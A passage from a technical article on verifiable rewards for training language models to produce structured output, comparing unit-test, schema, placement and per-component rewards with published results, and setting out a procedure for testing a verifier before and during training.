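
The last term discourages needlessly long sequences of calls. On a tool-call benchmark, weighting the two checks equally ($\alpha=0.5$) gave the highest peak accuracy, 41.38%, and using either check alone gave lower accuracy.

Developers can check converted documents with unit tests, small checks that each pass or fail. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) used them to train a model that turns PDF pages into text. The tests check, for example, that a phrase appears, that a page number has been left out, that the reading order is correct, that a table cell has the right neighbours, or that a formula looks right when rendered. The reward is the share of a page's tests that pass.

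Such tests can give equally good outputs the same score. If a caption floats beside a passage, the converted text may put it before or after the passage, but not in the middle. A test can require the second half of the passage to follow the first without interruption. Edit distance penalises one of the correct positions heavily and sometimes gives partial credit for the wrong one.

To produce the tests, a language model rebuilt each sampled page as HTML, and a program then rendered a new page from this HTML and derived the tests from the same file. The new page and its tests therefore matched even if the model had misread the original page. The team made 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages, about 14 per page, for only about $260 in total, or roughly $0.12 per page.

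After this training, the benchmark score rose from 78.5 to 82.4, and the score on tables rose from 72.9 to 84.9. Part of the gain may come from averaging the weights of six trained models, which the team introduced at the same time. The benchmark also uses the same kinds of tests as the reward. Infinity-Parser 7B, whose reward used edit distance, paragraph counts and structure, scored 82.5 according to its own developers. Unit tests evidently work as rewards, but these results don't show that they work better than a good similarity reward.

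Unit tests also cover only what someone chose to test. Poznanski and colleagues' program picks table cells to test at random, so an error in any other cell might not lower the score. For a medication table, a developer could generate a test for every dose.

### Training on validity and keys

Some structure-aware rewards mostly check form. In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write recipes as JSON. The reward adds points for valid JSON, required keys, formatting, token F1 against the reference and suitable length. The content score in the table combines token F1 with a language model's rating.

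| Training | Valid JSON | Structure correct | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 72.1% | 65.4% | 80.0 |
| All parts of the reward | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5 |
| Without the validity part | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0 |
| Without the key part | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0 |

Each part of the reward mainly improved what it measured. Removing the key part halved the share of outputs with the correct structure but left the content score almost unchanged. Under the published weights, a valid and well-formatted record with every value wrong earns 2.4 of a possible 2.9 points. Hu and Wu examined failed outputs by hand and found that most of those from the trained model were valid JSON with wrong values or had minor formatting faults. The only part that checks values is a similarity score, so this reward reduces the problem of wrong values less than its name suggests.

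In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 37,000 schemas. Their validator gives partial credit for the share of an output's tokens that are correct under the schema, even if the output doesn't parse. The table compares this method with fine-tuning. The first three numeric columns give the share of outputs that passed their schema tests, and the last two give scores on tool calls.

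| Model | Schema tests, untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning | Tool calls, fine-tuned | Tool calls, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5% | 56.5% | 72.5% | 64.1% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% | 52.7% | 70.1% |

Both models became much better at following schemas, but only the larger one also beat its fine-tuned version at tool calls. Most of this reward depends on whether an output fits the schema, and a tool call can fit its schema and still contain a wrong argument. In a shorter experiment with the smaller model, an all-or-nothing check raised the schema score from 28.5% to 31.2%, and the finer validator raised it to 35.6%. Having the model write comments about the structure before each value raised it to 44.9%.

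### Training on placement

The first version of *Right Values, Wrong Places*, which its team has since retitled and rewritten, reported a reward for putting values at the correct path. A program gave 1 point multiplied by the share of specified values at the right path, plus 0.3 multiplied by the share of required paths present. The team trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for 500 steps and tested it on 1,500 new tasks:

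| Training | Values at the right path | Values anywhere in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own best outputs | 28.1% | 31.9% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 57.9% | 83.1% |
| Reward for placement only | 62.1% | 69.6% |
| Reward for placement and paths | 62.9% | 86.9% |

Training with partial credit raised placement accuracy from 26% to 63%, but the all-or-nothing reward reached 58%, so partial credit explains little of the gain. By these averages, the share of values in the model's outputs that were in the wrong place rose from about 15% before training to about 28% afterwards. Much of the improvement must therefore come from outputs that parse and contain the values at all. When placement alone was rewarded, only about 11% of the values in the outputs were misplaced, but the outputs contained fewer of the values.

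On tables, training raised the rate of correctly formatted outputs from 26.5% to 85.5%, but placement accuracy only from 2.7% to 6.5%. The abstract of the current version doesn't mention the training experiment, so these figures are best treated as provisional.

### Crediting each part of an answer separately

Under ordinary GRPO, a wrong dose can also make the correct drug name beside it less likely. *CSPO* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this when training models to turn pictures of tables into LaTeX. A parser splits the code into components, such as the cell structure, the caption and the ruled lines, and GPT-4o checks whether each one matches the reference. CSPO then computes a separate advantage for each component and applies it only to that component's tokens. An overall reward for similarity and successful compilation still applies to every token.

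Suppose a group has one correct medication record, two with the wrong dose and one with the wrong drug. If the reward is the share of correct fields, every token of the wrong-drug record gets an advantage of −0.58, including the tokens of its correct dose. If each field is credited separately, that record's drug name gets −1.73 and its dose gets +1.00.

The next table compares methods of training a three-billion-parameter model, evaluated on 4,000 test tables. Tree similarity is a score based on tree edit distance. A table counts as fully correct if it compiles and GPT-4o finds no error in its structure, content or style.

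| Training | Tree similarity | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 87.1 | 39.8% |
| Overall reward | 87.7 | 42.0% |
| Overall and component rewards, added into one number | 87.7 | 42.2% |
| Component rewards applied to their own tokens | 87.9 | 45.2% |

Adding the component rewards into one number made almost no difference, but applying each reward to the right tokens improved the results. Tree similarity barely changed across the last three methods. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it stayed at 89.7 while the share of fully correct tables rose from 50.6% to 53.0%, so a developer who watched only tree similarity would have missed the improvement.

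### What does a verifier cost?

A program can derive the checks for keys and types from the schema, as Hu and Wu's does, but someone has to write the other rules, because a schema rarely records that Coumadin is warfarin or that two steps can be swapped. Hu and Wu also warn that a model trained for one schema may need retraining for a very different one. Constrained decoding avoids this training, but the software for it doesn't support every schema. When Lu and colleagues tried the constrained decoder XGrammar on their schema tests, most requests failed with an error for unsupported features, and only 7.65% of the outputs passed.

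Strict rules also reject valid variants, such as the unlisted wordings above. Listing more wordings helps for short fields with a limited range of answers. But a field such as `reason_for_change` can have too many correct answers to list, so it still needs a similarity score or a language model as judge.

Language models used as judges disagree with one another. Yang and colleagues had four of them assess the same trained model, and the share of tables judged fully correct ranged from 34.5% (GPT-5.2) to 45.2% (GPT-4o). All four ranked the three training methods in the same order, so their verdicts are more trustworthy for comparing methods than for estimating how many tables are right. GPT-4o agreed with people in about 90% of 500 sampled cases. If a judge made independent errors on 10% of free-text fields, it would assess every field correctly in only 59% of records with five such fields.

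Judging also adds computation to training. With 5,000 training tables, two passes and eight answers per table, Yang and colleagues needed verdicts on about 80,000 answers. A verifier can limit both the added computation and the effect of the judge's errors by sending only the free-text fields to the judge, which then can't mark a wrong dose as correct.

### A test to run before using any score

A developer can estimate how often a score will fail by giving it records whose correctness is already known:

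1. Collect a few hundred references from the real task.
2. Corrupt each reference with one error at a time: a wrong number, a wrong name, a value at the wrong path or two steps in the wrong order. Add a reversed instruction if the record has free text.
3. Rewrite each reference without changing its meaning, by reordering keys, changing the number format, using an alias or rewording a step.
4. Apply the same corruptions to the reworded records, so that right and wrong records both include some that share many words with the reference and some that share few.
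5. Have a person check a sample, because a program can corrupt a record without making it wrong, for example by swapping two equal doses.
6. Score every record, then report the acceptance rate for each type of error and each type of rewrite.
7. Pair right and wrong records from the same reference that have similar word overlap, and count inversions and ties.

Step 4 follows the design that Frias used for embeddings. The matching in step 7 shows whether a score measures anything besides shared words. For example, the heparin record and the correct record with a dose of 2.50 form a matched pair, and token F1 and ROUGE-L can't separate them. The developer should also run an unmatched test on real model outputs.

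The table below shows the test applied to the warfarin record, using one example of each main type of error and the five correct variants scored earlier. It compares each wrong record with each correct one, for 20 pairs in all, without matching them. For token F1 and ROUGE-L, a score of at least 0.9 counts as acceptance.

| Result | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose of 25 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
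| Heparin | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Patient and drug swapped | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| First two steps reversed | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Correct variants accepted | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Inversions | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ties | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The verifier's perfect result is expected, because its lists contain exactly these variants. A fair test needs rewrites by someone who hasn't seen the rules. It also needs enough records, because a verifier that accepts none of 100 corrupted records could still have a true acceptance rate as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 records, again with none accepted.

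NVIDIA's guide adds some cases that are easy to forget: an empty output, an output with two different final answers, extreme numbers and deeply nested records. It also recommends storing the extracted answer and each component's result along with the reward, so that a developer can see whether a low reward came from a parsing failure, a missing alias or a wrong value.

The verifier needs testing during training as well as before it, because the model's outputs change as it learns. Rerunning an unchanged verifier on the same corrupted references would only repeat the earlier results, so the developer should sample recent high-reward outputs every hundred steps or so and have a person or a stricter program check them. Any new kinds of mistake can go into the set of corruptions. If the share of wrong records among these outputs rises, the developer can correct the verifier and resume training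 from a copy of the model saved before the rise.
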